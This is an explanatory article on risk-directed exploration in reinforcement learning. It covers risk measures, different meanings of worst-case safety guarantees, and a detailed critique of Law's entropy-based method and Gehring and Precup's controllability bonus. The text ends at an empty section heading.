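# Risk-directed exploration in reinforcement learning and its worst-case safety guarantees

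## What exploration, risk and a safety guarantee mean

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a game-playing program or a robot's controller learns how to act by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. The agent doesn't know in advance which actions are good, so it has to explore, which means sometimes trying an action whose result it cannot predict. A bad action in a video game loses some points, but a bad action by a model helicopter may cause a crash that no later learning can repair. Risk-directed exploration methods compute a number for the risk of each action and use it to decide what the agent tries next. This can make dangerous actions rarer, but whether it can rule them out depends on what the number measures and what kind of guarantee is required.

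Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy would only need to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

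In practice the agent has to estimate them. Q-learning, the classic method, does this one step at a time. The agent takes action a in state s, sees the reward r and the next state s′, and computes the temporal-difference (TD) error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The temporal-difference error δ is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the value the agent predicted. The agent adds a fraction α of this error to its estimate, so Q(s,a) becomes Q(s,a) + αδ. Suppose the estimate was 5, the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has value 3, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Then δ = 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −1.3, and with α = 0.1 the estimate drops to 4.87.

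Always taking the action that looks best while the estimates are still poor would lock in early mistakes. The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy choice, which takes a random action with probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise. Boltzmann choice instead gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how evenly the agent tries the actions. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the two for a pair of actions, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 1. When the estimated values are 4.9 and 5.1, epsilon-greedy takes the worse action 5% of the time and Boltzmann choice 45%. When they are 1 and 9, epsilon-greedy still does so 5% of the time, but Boltzmann choice almost never does.

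That constant 5% is dangerous if the worse action is fatal. An agent that must pass through a hundred states, each offering one fatal action out of two, has a 99% chance of taking a fatal one along the way. Boltzmann choice picks the fatal action less often, but only after the estimate for that action has fallen, and Q-learning lowers the estimate by trying the action. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions" and warn that epsilon-greedy may constantly crash a learning helicopter.

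### Bonuses for unfamiliar actions

Random tries are also wasteful, since the agent keeps repeating things it already understands. Directed exploration replaces the coin toss with an exploration bonus B(s,a) of weight w, and the agent takes the action with the highest total:

$$a = \arg\max_{a} \; Q(s,a) + w\,B(s,a)$$

A common bonus shrinks with the number of earlier tries. For a simple predictor that starts every count at one, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) derives a bonus of 1/√(N+1), where N is how often the agent has already seen an observation. If the same formula is applied to actions, an action with 99 earlier tries gets a bonus of 0.1 and an untried one gets 1. With w = 10, the action with 99 tries scores 6 if it is worth 5, while an untried action with an initial estimate of 0 scores 10, so the agent takes the untried one.

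Many methods add the exploration bonus to the reward, so it affects the Q-value only through later updates. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) point out in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that such a bonus works retroactively, so it can encourage a return to a state but not a first visit. A bonus added directly to the value, as in the formula above, can be high for actions the agent has never taken. Wahab et al. also observe that most work still uses epsilon-greedy, probably because directed methods are harder to add to an existing algorithm.

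These bonuses rely on optimism, which means acting on the best value the data still allow. An untried action may lead to a better policy, and if it turns out badly, the agent learns from it and the bonus shrinks. This is a good argument as long as the agent survives its mistakes. The sum Q + wB does not distinguish an unexplored corridor from an unexplored cliff edge, and the cliff edge keeps its high bonus because a sensible agent has stayed away from it. R-max, an algorithm from 2003, even assigns the maximum possible value to every unknown state. García and Fernández consider this unsafe on its own, since other work in the field treats unknown states as the dangerous ones.

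An agent that starts with no knowledge must enter a bad state before it can label the state as bad. García and Fernández conclude that in high-risk environments, no agent can completely avoid undesirable situations without external knowledge, meaning knowledge from outside its own interaction with the system. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) argues the same for fully general environments, where an agent needs some outside guidance to guarantee safety.

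Risk-directed exploration has the same structure as directed exploration, but the term B measures risk. The sign of B determines whether the agent seeks or avoids risk. Law (2005) weighted action choice by entropy and expected reward, and Gehring and Precup (2013) gave a bonus for predictable states. In both cases, the agent learns the risk term from experience, as it does the Q-values.

### Measuring risk

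A risk measure turns a distribution of outcomes into one number that expresses how severe its spread or bad tail is. Common risk measures can disagree sharply, even for a single choice with a single payment. Suppose action A always pays 1. Action B pays 2 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05. Action C mirrors B, paying 0.8 with probability 0.95 and 12.8 with probability 0.05.

| Action | Mean | Variance | 10% CVaR | Worst outcome |
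|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.4 | 6.84 | −4 | −10 |
| C | 1.4 | 6.84 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An agent that considers only the mean is indifferent between B and C and prefers either to A. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, distinguishes A from the others, but it is 6.84 for both B and C, although B's rare event is a disaster and C's is a windfall. García and Fernández list this among the defects of variance as a measure of risk, along with its tendency to understate rare and severe events. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) nevertheless defends the trade-off between mean and variance for manufacturing, where engineers already aim to control process variability.

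Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average result over the worst fraction α of outcomes. *R2L* (2025) gives the definition in terms of the quantile function F⁻¹, which maps a probability u to the outcome below which a share u of the results lie:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

The worst tenth of B's results consists of the 5% chance of −10 and another 5% in which B pays 2. The average is (0.05 × (−10) + 0.05 × 2)/0.1 = −4. Some papers instead define CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or beyond the quantile, as *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for costs. The two definitions agree on continuous distributions but not on B. B's 10% quantile is 2 and every outcome is at or below 2, so the second definition gives 1.4, the plain mean. Anyone computing CVaR on discrete outcomes such as crashes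 has to use the integral.

CVaR equals the mean when the fraction α is 1 and approaches the worst outcome as α approaches 0 (*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, 2025). For B, CVaR is 2 − 0.6/α whenever α is at least 0.05, so an agent that maximises CVaR prefers the certain payment of A at every α below 0.6. The worst outcome ignores probability. B would still score −10 if the loss came once in a million tries, which is why *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) calls the worst outcome the most risk-averse measure. Another measure, the entropic one, can act as a bonus or a penalty depending on a single parameter.

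All of these measures calculate risk from the rewards, which is a limitation. García and Fernández describe a grid-world example by Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) in which the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and entering an error state ends the episode. The agent's moves go astray with probability 0.21, so no route is completely safe. A policy that heads for the error states has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals, and every policy has the same worst outcome. Neither measure shows that the first policy is more dangerous, because the reward includes no penalty for entering an error state.

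### Chance and ignorance

The table assumes that the odds are known. A learning agent does not know them, which introduces a different kind of uncertainty. *Policy Learning under Uncertainty and Risk* (Luo, 2024) makes the usual distinction between chance uncertainty and model uncertainty. Chance (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and in the agent's own policy, and it remains no matter how much data the agent gathers. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from limited data, and good exploration can remove it.

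An agent that tries B twenty times has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing a payment of 2 every time. In that case, it estimates B's variance as 0 and both its CVaR and its worst outcome as 2. B then ties with A on variance and looks better on every other measure in the table. The agent would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the loss at least once. So a risk measure that the agent computes from its own experience is least reliable early in learning, when the agent most needs a warning.

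Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty also undermines ordinary exploration. In one environment analysed in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, the agent can keep a random display switched on and continue collecting a prediction-based reward for randomness it already understands, while learning nothing about the world. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore argues that a bonus should separate the two kinds and fade to zero once the agent understands the local dynamics. The separation also matters for safety, because a penalty on model uncertainty should shrink as evidence comes in, while a penalty on chance uncertainty should be permanent.

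### Three meanings of "worst case"

The phrase "worst case" has at least three meanings in this literature. The oldest is the worst outcome that chance can produce. Under this meaning, the agent looks for the policy whose worst possible run is least bad, even if it knows the odds perfectly. It will always reject B, because no amount of data changes the −10.

Elsewhere the worst case is the worst model that the data still allow. García and Fernández write this criterion as

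$$\max_{\pi} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}[R]$$

where π is the policy, R the return and 𝒫 the set of transition models that remain plausible. The agent still averages over luck and is pessimistic only about its own ignorance. Suppose it knows that B pays either 2 or −10 but not how often, and it has seen twenty payments of 2. Loss rates up to about 14% are still compatible with that record at 95% confidence, and at 14% the mean of B is roughly 0.3, so the agent chooses A. After 35 tries without a loss even the worst plausible model would put B above 1, and the agent would switch.

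Two features of this calculation recur in the methods that give guarantees. First, the agent had to be told that −10 is the largest possible loss, because twenty good payments don't show how large a loss could be. Second, a purely pessimistic agent would never have collected those payments. With no data, the plausible models include one in which B always loses, so the agent takes A and learns nothing about B. It needs something other than pessimism to make it explore. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* addresses this over-caution by adding optimism within limits on cost.

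The remaining meaning is the worst moment during learning. An agent may end up with a safe policy but do serious damage while learning it. If it tries B 59 times to be fairly sure of seeing the loss, it incurs about three losses on average before it settles on A. García and Fernández observe that most methods with a modified objective are designed to produce a safe final policy, with little regard for safe exploration before then. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-support Q-learning*, still find that most safe methods allow the agent to explore unsafe states during training, and they aim to eliminate such visits entirely.

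### Four kinds of guarantee

Guarantees also differ, and the weakest for safety purposes is convergence in the limit. Luo states the classic theorem that Q-learning's estimates in a finite Markov decision process converge to the optimal Q-values with probability 1, provided that for every state and action the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A step size of 1/n at the nth try satisfies this. But the agent updates Q(s,a) only when it takes action a in state s, so the step sizes can add up to infinity only if it takes every action in every state infinitely often. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee safety during learning, and its conditions require the agent to take unsafe actions, including those that crash a helicopter.

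A bound on regret is more informative because it covers the whole learning period. Regret is the total value the agent loses during learning compared with following the best policy from the start. If it grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average loss per step goes to zero. If regret is measured by mean reward, B is the best action, so an agent that always takes B has zero regret even though it loses 10 about once in twenty tries. An agent that always takes the safer action, A, adds 0.4 to its regret at every step. If regret is instead defined through a risk measure such as 10% CVaR, A becomes the best action and each choice of B adds 5 to the regret. Even then, a bound on the total allows the agent to incur all the permitted regret early and in one place.

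The guarantee that most current work on safe reinforcement learning pursues is a bound on expected cost in each episode. It belongs to the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost signal next to the reward. The agent maximises its expected return subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where J_c(π) is the expected discounted cost of policy π and d is the limit. A simple way to pursue this is to subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and adjust the multiple as the agent learns. According to Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, this method gives no strict assurance until it has converged. Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, does better. It changes the policy in small steps and bounds the expected cost after each one:

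$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here δ (no longer the TD error) limits the size of the step, and ε is the largest shift in expected cost, over all states, caused by the new policy's choice of action. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400 times ε, so at such settings the inequality alone rules out very little. Kushwaha and colleagues report that the algorithm nevertheless maintained safety throughout the training of neural-network controllers, so its steps were evidently much better than the bound guarantees. The guarantee also holds only if the current policy already meets the limit, so someone has to supply a safe initial policy.

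And the bound limits only the average cost. If a catastrophe has cost 1 and the limit is 0.05, a policy can end one episode in twenty in catastrophe and still comply. If each episode had a single choice, always taking B would comply.

Ideally, the helicopter would be safe at every step with high probability. Methods that offer this typically keep the agent inside a certified safe set, which contains the states or actions that the data and assumptions so far show to be safe with high probability. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), for example, the agent holds an upper and a lower bound on how hazardous each state is. A state counts as safe if its upper bound is below the permitted threshold and unsafe if its lower bound is above that threshold. The rest stay undecided until more data arrive. The agent bounds the hazard of states it has not visited by using a known limit on how fast the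 hazard can change between neighbouring states. Kushwaha and colleagues note that guarantees during learning typically need extra assumptions of this sort, such as well-behaved dynamics or an initial safe policy.

A safety guarantee that holds with "high probability" may cover a single step or the entire run, and the difference is large. A one-in-a-thousand risk of failure at each step gives a 63% chance of at least one failure over a thousand steps.

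### How surveys divide the field

In their survey, García and Fernández sorted the methods of their time into two main branches. Methods in the first branch change the objective, so that the agent maximises its worst-case return, a mixture of return and risk, or its return under constraints. Methods in the second keep the objective but change how the agent explores. Most of these use external knowledge, such as a good starting point, a set of demonstrations, or advice from a teacher. The few others use risk-directed exploration, and the survey's overview lists two such works, one by Law and one by Gehring and Precup.

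Changing the objective and changing exploration overlap, as García and Fernández acknowledge, because an agent with a different objective will also explore differently. The distinction is still useful in practice, because when the objective includes risk, the learned values mix risk with reward and no longer show an action's true long-term value. A risk-directed agent learns its Q-values separately from risk, so one can drop the risk term later and recover the ordinary optimal policy.

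García and Fernández write that risk-directed methods "only introduce a bias in the exploration process" and satisfy no constraints, whether hard or with a fixed probability of violation. The methods can steer the agent away from danger once it has estimated the risk term well, but they fail to detect risky situations in the early steps. García and Fernández add that imposing Gehring and Precup's measure of predictability as a constraint would produce a different algorithm, which would belong in the other branch. On this view, a risk measure alone does not guarantee safety, because a guarantee requires a constraint and a means of enforcing it.

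Later surveys have focused on constraints. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wachi, Shen and Sui described the constrained criterion as a prevalent approach and organised the survey by how constraints are formulated. Kushwaha and colleagues (2025, revised April 2026) divide methods into constrained optimisation, safety shields that override unsafe actions, risk-sensitive methods, and extensions to several agents. They separately grade constraints, from limits that must hold at every step, through limits on the probability of failure or on CVaR, to limits on expected cost. Tomashevskiy's *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods For Nonstationary Environments* (2026) covers agents in changing environments and classifies both the constraints and the mechanisms that keep learning safe.

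Kushwaha and colleagues sort safe reinforcement learning methods into four groups, none of them specific to risk-directed exploration. In their classification, risk measures appear in the objective or in a constraint, and methods now keep exploration safe largely through shields and cautious policy updates. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues judge that most safe reinforcement learning approaches do not guarantee safety, and they reserve the term "provably safe" for those that do.

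## Law's method: action choice weighted by entropy and expected reward

The older of the two risk-directed methods comes from Law's (2005) master's thesis at McGill University, *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Law was troubled that learning takes place over "multiple reincarnations of the agent", in which the agent dies, the experimenter restarts it, and it learns from the death. Law wanted the agent to consider the immediate danger of each action at every step while it was still learning.

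### The risk of an action

Law started from two intuitions about risky actions, namely that they may lead to something bad and that their effects are hard to predict. The risk of action a in state s combines the two:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(s,a) = \lambda H_a(s) - (1-\lambda)\,\frac{E[R \mid s,a]}{\max_{b} |E[R \mid s,b]|}$$

H_a(s) is the entropy of the next state, −Σ P(s′|s,a) ln P(s′|s,a). It is 0 when the action has only one possible next state, and ln n when n next states are equally likely. The fraction is the action's expected immediate reward divided by the largest absolute expected reward among the actions available in that state, so it lies between −1 and 1. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between unpredictability and low expected reward. García and Fernández describe the fraction as an expected return, but Law's formula includes only the reward of the next step. Longer-term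 consequences affect the choice through the Q-value.

The formula adapts a measure that Jiping Yang and Wanhua Qiu proposed in 2005 for ranking gambles. *Normalized Expected Utility-Entropy Measure of Risk* (2014) restates their version, which divides by the largest expected utility and assumes that utilities are never negative. A negative reward for falling off a cliff breaks that assumption. If two actions had expected rewards of −0.1 and −1, the original denominator would be −0.1, the ratios would be 1 and 10, and the worse action would seem safer. The absolute value in Law's denominator prevents this reversal.

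Law illustrates unpredictability with two gambles that both pay 100 on average. One pays 300 with probability 0.2 and 50 otherwise. The other has four outcomes: 210 and 190 with probability 0.2 each, and two that pay 33.3 with probability 0.3 each. Law considers the two-outcome gamble less risky because it generally pays more and its effects are easier to predict. By variance it would be the riskier one, at 10,000 against about 6,700. Entropy does not reflect how far apart the payments are, because it depends only on the probabilities.

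The agent needs transition probabilities and expected rewards to compute the risk term. Either someone supplies them, or the agent estimates them by counting how often each action led to each next state and averaging the rewards it saw. The agent uses this model only for the risk term and learns its Q-values by ordinary temporal-difference updates.

### From risk to a choice

Law combines the risk of an action with its Q-value to get a risk-adjusted utility:

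$$U_r(s,a) = p\,(1 - \mathrm{Risk}(s,a)) + (1-p)\,Q(s,a)$$

The parameter p sets the weight on risk, from 0 (only the Q-value counts) to 1 (only risk counts). The agent then chooses by Boltzmann exploration with U_r in place of Q, taking each action with probability proportional to exp(U_r(s,a)/τ).

Suppose p = 0.6 and τ = 0.05, and all Q-values are still at their initial value of 0. An action with risk 0 has utility 0.6, and an action with risk 0.5 has utility 0.3. The agent is exp(0.3/0.05), or about 400, times as likely to choose the safer action, so it takes the riskier one only 0.25% of the time. A plain Boltzmann agent would choose each action half the time because their Q-values are equal. So if the risk term is right, it protects the agent even before the Q-values contain any information.

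Law's method keeps risk in a separate term, whereas several earlier methods built caution into the Q-values. Heger's pessimistic learning, for example, bases each estimate on the worst result. Law objected that this approach loses the true long-term values and that a conservative update rule can make the final policy far too cautious. Law also argued that an action with high long-term value may have fatal short-term consequences, so the agent should look at both. A separate risk term avoids these problems, at least in principle.

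The constant p in the utility is the same for every action and cancels out of the Boltzmann formula. What remains is

$$\pi(s,a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathrm{Risk}(s,a)}{\tau/(1-p)}\right)$$

For p below 1, the method is equivalent to Boltzmann action selection with a risk penalty of weight p/(1 − p) and a higher temperature, τ/(1 − p). At p = 0.6, the weight is 1.5 and the temperature rises from 0.05 to 0.125.

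The higher temperature explains why, as Law noticed, the agent chooses bad actions more often. For two equally risky actions with Q-values of 0 and −1, plain Boltzmann choice at τ = 0.05 takes the worse one about twice in a billion tries. At p = 0.8, the agent takes it 1.8% of the time because the factor (1 − p) shrinks the difference between the Q-values. Law attributed this to the safety term, which can be positive even for risky actions and so raises the utility of bad ones, but when the risks are equal, the safety terms cancel. Law suggested looking for a differently shaped choice function, perhaps one modelled on prospect theory, an account of how people treat gains and losses differently. However, multiplying the temperature by (1 − p) would remove the effect for any p below 1.

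### Looking two steps ahead

A risk measure based only on the next step cannot detect a danger until the agent is one step away from it. Suppose an action always leads to a ledge where even the best move carries a 10% chance of a fall. The action has a risk of 0 because it has no entropy and no bad reward.

Law therefore also defined a two-step version. Its entropy adds the expected entropy of the following move:

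$$H^{II}_a(s) = H_a(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, H_{a^*}(s')$$

Here a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. A two-step expected reward replaces the one-step reward in the same way. If it adds the rewards of both moves, stepping onto the ledge has an entropy of 0.33 and an expected reward of −0.1, and the agent can detect the danger one move earlier. The lookahead depends on the Q-values, which are all 0 at the start of learning, so every action in s′ ties for best and the agent examines an arbitrary one.

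### Where the measure misjudges danger

A small example shows the formula's defects. Let λ = 0.5, and suppose the agent chooses between a dangerous action and a harmless one that leads to a known cell with reward 0. Each row of the table is a separate state with its own dangerous action.

| Dangerous action | Entropy | Expected reward | After normalising | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a fall, reward −1 | 0.33 | −0.1 | −1 | 0.66 |
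| Certain fall, reward −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 10% chance of a fall, reward −1,000 | 0.33 | −100 | −1 | 0.66 |
| Certain scratch, reward −0.001 | 0 | −0.001 | −1 | 0.5 |

A certain fall scores as less risky than a 10% chance of the same fall. Each comes from the worst action available in its own state, so both have the same normalised reward, but the 10% chance also has entropy, which raises its risk score. Normalising also hides the size of the danger, so a fall a thousand times as harmful gets the same score. This helps a cautious agent in one way, because even a slight chance of a fall gets the full penalty if no other action in that state has a non-zero expected reward.

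These misjudgements can affect the agent's choices because they also occur between actions in the same state, which are the only actions it compares. If the only choices are a certain fall and a 50% chance of a fall, the certain fall has risk 0.5 and the even chance has risk 0.60. An agent with p = 1 and τ = 0.05 would take the certain fall 87% of the time. With λ at 0.5, a certain fall is rated less risky than any chance of a fall between about 35% and certainty.

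The number of possible outcomes also affects the risk score. An action that scatters the agent evenly over six harmless cells has an entropy of ln 6 and a risk of 0.90, while a 50% chance of a fatal fall in the same state would score 0.85. *Normalized Expected Utility-Entropy Measure of Risk* later proposed dividing the entropy by ln n, its maximum for n outcomes. This ranks the two actions correctly, with 0.5 for the harmless one and 1 for the possible fall. But the certain fall still scores 0.5, below the 10% chance of a fall, which now scores 0.73. Fischer and Kleine (2007), in *Remarks on "A measure of risk and a decision-making model"*, had already criticised the theoretical basis of the original entropy measure and questioned its usefulness, both for advising people how to choose and for describing how they actually choose.

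Learned Q-values can correct some of these errors. With p = 0.6, τ = 0.05 and accurate Q-values for the immediate danger, the agent takes the certain fall about once in 1.2 million choices and the 10% gamble about once in 6,300, so it correctly ranks the certain fall as worse. While the Q-values are still 0, it takes the certain fall seven times as often as the gamble. The ranking is therefore worst at the start of learning, when the agent depends most on the risk term.

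The definition also has no rule for states where every action has an expected reward of 0, which makes the fraction 0/0. A program presumably has to set the fraction to 0, which leaves only entropy. The 0/0 case is normal in Law's test environments, where only the goal and the cliff have rewards.

### The cliff-world experiments

Law tested λ separately in a grid with a cliff and a patch of slippery cells, giving the agent the true model. With λ = 1, where only entropy counted, the learned route stayed far from the slippery patch. With λ = 0 it passed much closer to the patch, and with λ = 0.5 it kept away from both the patch and the cliff. Standard Boltzmann action selection produced the shortest route, which went straight through the slippery cells.

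The main experiments used two grids of 20 by 20 cells, one with the cliff close to the agent's route and one with the cliff far away. The agent could move up, down, left or right. It reached the intended cell with probability 0.8 and otherwise slipped into a neighbour of that cell. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, falling off the cliff earned a reward of −1, and either event ended the episode. Each run lasted 100 episodes, and Law averaged the results over 20 runs. All runs used λ = 0.5, τ = 0.05, a step size of 0.25 and the two-step risk measure. The values of p were 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

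Law ran both Q-learning and Sarsa but concentrated on Sarsa. Sarsa's update uses the Q-value of the action a′ that the agent actually takes next, where Q-learning uses the best one:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

With the true model and the cliff close by, intermediate values of p did best, and their training scores were higher from the first episodes. At p = 0 the method reduces to plain Boltzmann choice, and the results matched it. At p = 1 the agent wandered for about 40,000 steps per episode, probably because of the undefined fraction. Away from the cliff and the goal it had only entropy to go by, and entropy was much the same for every move, so it had no reason to head for the goal. It fell only about once in 57,000 steps, but it took so many steps that it slipped off the cliff in about 70% of episodes. It still learned a fairly good policy,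 which Law attributes to the enormous amount of experience it gathered.

The true model gives the agent a large advantage, however, because the agent knows where the cliff is before its first move. Law explains in the background chapter that anyone who has the full model can compute the best policy by dynamic programming, without trying any actions. The early safety in these runs therefore came from knowledge that would have made exploration unnecessary.

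When the Sarsa agent had to learn the model, it needed twice as many trials to reach the same training score, and its test scores were significantly worse. Its early estimates were probably poor, because a dangerous action can look harmless until it causes a fall. The errors in the learned model were smallest for intermediate values of p. Law suggests that the agent with p = 1 kept revisiting the same states, while the agent with p = 0 died too soon to visit many states.

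Law also compared the method, at p = 0.6, with plain Boltzmann choice and two kinds of directed exploration. A counter-based agent gets a bonus for moves towards rarely visited states, and a recency-based agent gets one for actions it has not tried for a long time. Under Sarsa, both generally scored better than plain Boltzmann choice in training and worse in testing. The risk-directed agent scored better than all three in both training and testing, except that its learned policy could be worse than the plain Boltzmann agent's when it had to learn the model and the cliff was close by.

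That exception matters more than the other three settings, because an agent that needs safe exploration has no model and has danger nearby. Law acknowledges that a grid with a distant cliff suits the method, since the agent can reach the goal without going near the danger, while a recency bonus leads it to explore near the cliff. Q-learning did better, and still beat plain Boltzmann choice in training and testing with a learned model and a nearby cliff.

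Even the favourable results don't show how much of the gain came from the risk term and how much from the change in effective temperature. Law kept τ at 0.05 in every run, which gave the agent with p = 0.6 an effective temperature of 0.125, and the agents it was compared with had no matching change.

### Optimality in the limit

An agent that visits only low-risk states may never sample enough of its environment to find the best policy. Law accepts this and would give up some optimality to keep the agent alive. But Law claims that for p below 1 "optimality can still be achieved in the limit", an advantage over methods that alter the Q-values. Law offers no proof, and whether the claim holds depends on the learning rule.

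The convergence claim largely holds for Q-learning. The theorem requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and Boltzmann choice ensures this as long as the risks are finite and the agent can always get back to every state. Law's fixed step size of 0.25 doesn't meet the theorem's condition on step sizes, so the estimates would keep fluctuating in a world with random slips. With shrinking steps they would converge. Convergence doesn't require p < 1, since the Q-values would converge even at p = 1, although the agent would then ignore them when choosing actions.

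The Q-values converge, but with p and τ fixed, the agent never stops applying the risk penalty or taking random actions. Suppose one action is worth 0.9 with risk 0.3, and another is worth 0.7 with risk 0. At p = 0.6, the penalty reduces the first to 0.45, so the agent will always favour the second. To get the optimal policy, someone has to switch off the risk term after training and let the agent take the action with the highest Q-value.

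The claim that Law's risk term leaves the Q-values untouched fails in general for Sarsa. The risk term influences which action the agent takes next, and the value of that action goes into the update. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, explain that because Sarsa learns the value of its own actions, its Q-values can become optimal only if its choices do. They give a three-state example with γ = 0.9 in which the best action in one state is worth 75.8 and the alternative 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, it will sometimes make a bad move later, and the two values become 58.6 and 58.8, which reverses their order. The reversal is sensible for an agent that will go on exploring, since the learned values are those of the exploring agent.

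Sarsa is not even certain to converge. Singh and colleagues prove convergence for two classes of behaviour, one in which exploration fades away and one in which action probabilities depend only on the ranking of the Q-values. Boltzmann choice at a fixed temperature belongs to neither class. This rule is Law's method at p = 0, a case the claim covers. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a small Markov decision process in which Sarsa with this rule oscillates between two sets of values. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) proves a related result for planning with a known model. A planner that averages Q-values with Boltzmann weights reaches the optimal values if the temperature falls to 0, but for a fixed temperature the theory only bounds the error.

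The remedy for Sarsa is to shrink both the risk weight and the temperature over time, slowly enough that the agent still tries every action. Singh and colleagues give a suitable schedule for ordinary Boltzmann choice. In each state, 1/τ grows with the logarithm of the number of visits, divided by the largest current gap between Q-values. Doina Precup, who supervised the thesis, later made a similar point with Gehring in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors* (2013). They write that their own bonus would have to decrease over time for optimality in the limit, but they consider such a scheme of little practical use.

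### A cliff between the agent and the goal

Law also objects that caution can itself be fatal. If a cliff separates the agent from the cheese it is looking for, a risk-directed agent stays on the safe side, never approaches the cheese and eventually runs out of resources.

The convergence theorem implies that a Boltzmann agent will eventually cross if there is a passable route, but in practice the agent can stay stuck for good. Suppose the crossing takes five dangerous steps in a row, and the agent takes each with the 0.25% probability from the earlier example, turning back otherwise. The chance that it attempts all five is about one in ten trillion.

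Law replies that the agent should change its attitude to risk with its circumstances, as some animals do. In a 1990 study by Caraco and colleagues, yellow-eyed juncos could feed at a station that always gave three seeds or at one that gave none or six with equal probability. The birds preferred the fixed station at 19°C, when three seeds were enough to maintain their energy, but switched to the variable one at 1°C, when three were too few. Law suggests varying p in a similar way, either on a fixed schedule or in response to the situation, but kept it constant in every experiment and left open how to vary it.

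Varying p would not be enough, though. Raising it from 0 to 1 takes the agent from ignoring risk to complete caution, and preferring the gamble, as the juncos do, would require a negative weight on risk. Even at p = 0, an agent that has never reached the cheese has no reason to go near the cliff, because its Q-values contain only zeros and the penalties from earlier falls.

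## Gehring and Precup's method: a bonus for predictable states

To compute Law's entropy measure, the agent needs a model of where each action leads. Gehring and Precup do without the model by using a number that a learning agent computes at every step anyway, the TD error δ. If an action's TD errors are usually small, the agent can predict what follows from it, and Gehring and Precup call such an action controllable. For an agent that follows a fixed policy π, they define controllability as

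$$C^{\pi}(s,a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,|\delta_t| \;\big|\; s_t = s,\; a_t = a\,\big]$$

C is never positive, and it is 0 only for an action whose outcome always matches the prediction. The agent learns C alongside its Q-values. After each step it moves C a small fraction α′ of the way towards −|δ|:

$$C(s,a) \leftarrow C(s,a) - \alpha'\,\big(|\delta| + C(s,a)\big)$$

If C is −2, the new error is 5 and α′ is 0.01, C drops to −2.03. Gehring and Precup set α′ = βα with β below 1, so C changes more slowly than Q and is less affected by noise from Q-values that are still inaccurate.

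The agent then takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + wC(s,a). Since C is at most 0, the exploration bonus is a penalty on unpredictable actions, weighted by w.

### Cost and convergence

The extra work per step is small because the agent already has δ. In large problems, where a table of states is out of the question, the agent describes each state by a list of features φ(s) and estimates Q(s,a) as a weighted sum of them. C gets its own weights u_a over the same features, and the update becomes

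$$u_a \leftarrow u_a - \alpha'\,\big(|\delta| + u_a^{\top}\varphi(s)\big)\,\varphi(s)$$

The method's computing requirements grow in proportion to the number of features. Gehring and Precup contrast this with exploration methods that build a model, whose requirements grow with the square of that number. Their helicopter task has 4,608 features, so a table of all pairs would have about 21 million entries, while C needs 4,608 extra weights per action.

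The convergence argument assumes a fixed policy, but an exploring agent's policy changes as Q and C change. Gehring and Precup treat the updates of Q and C as one update of a combined vector and cite a standard theorem about such iterations, but they leave out the proof. Like the convergence theorem for Q-learning, the argument doesn't limit how many dangerous actions the agent takes during learning, so C converges even if the fixed policy regularly leads the agent off a cliff.

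### What a large TD error means

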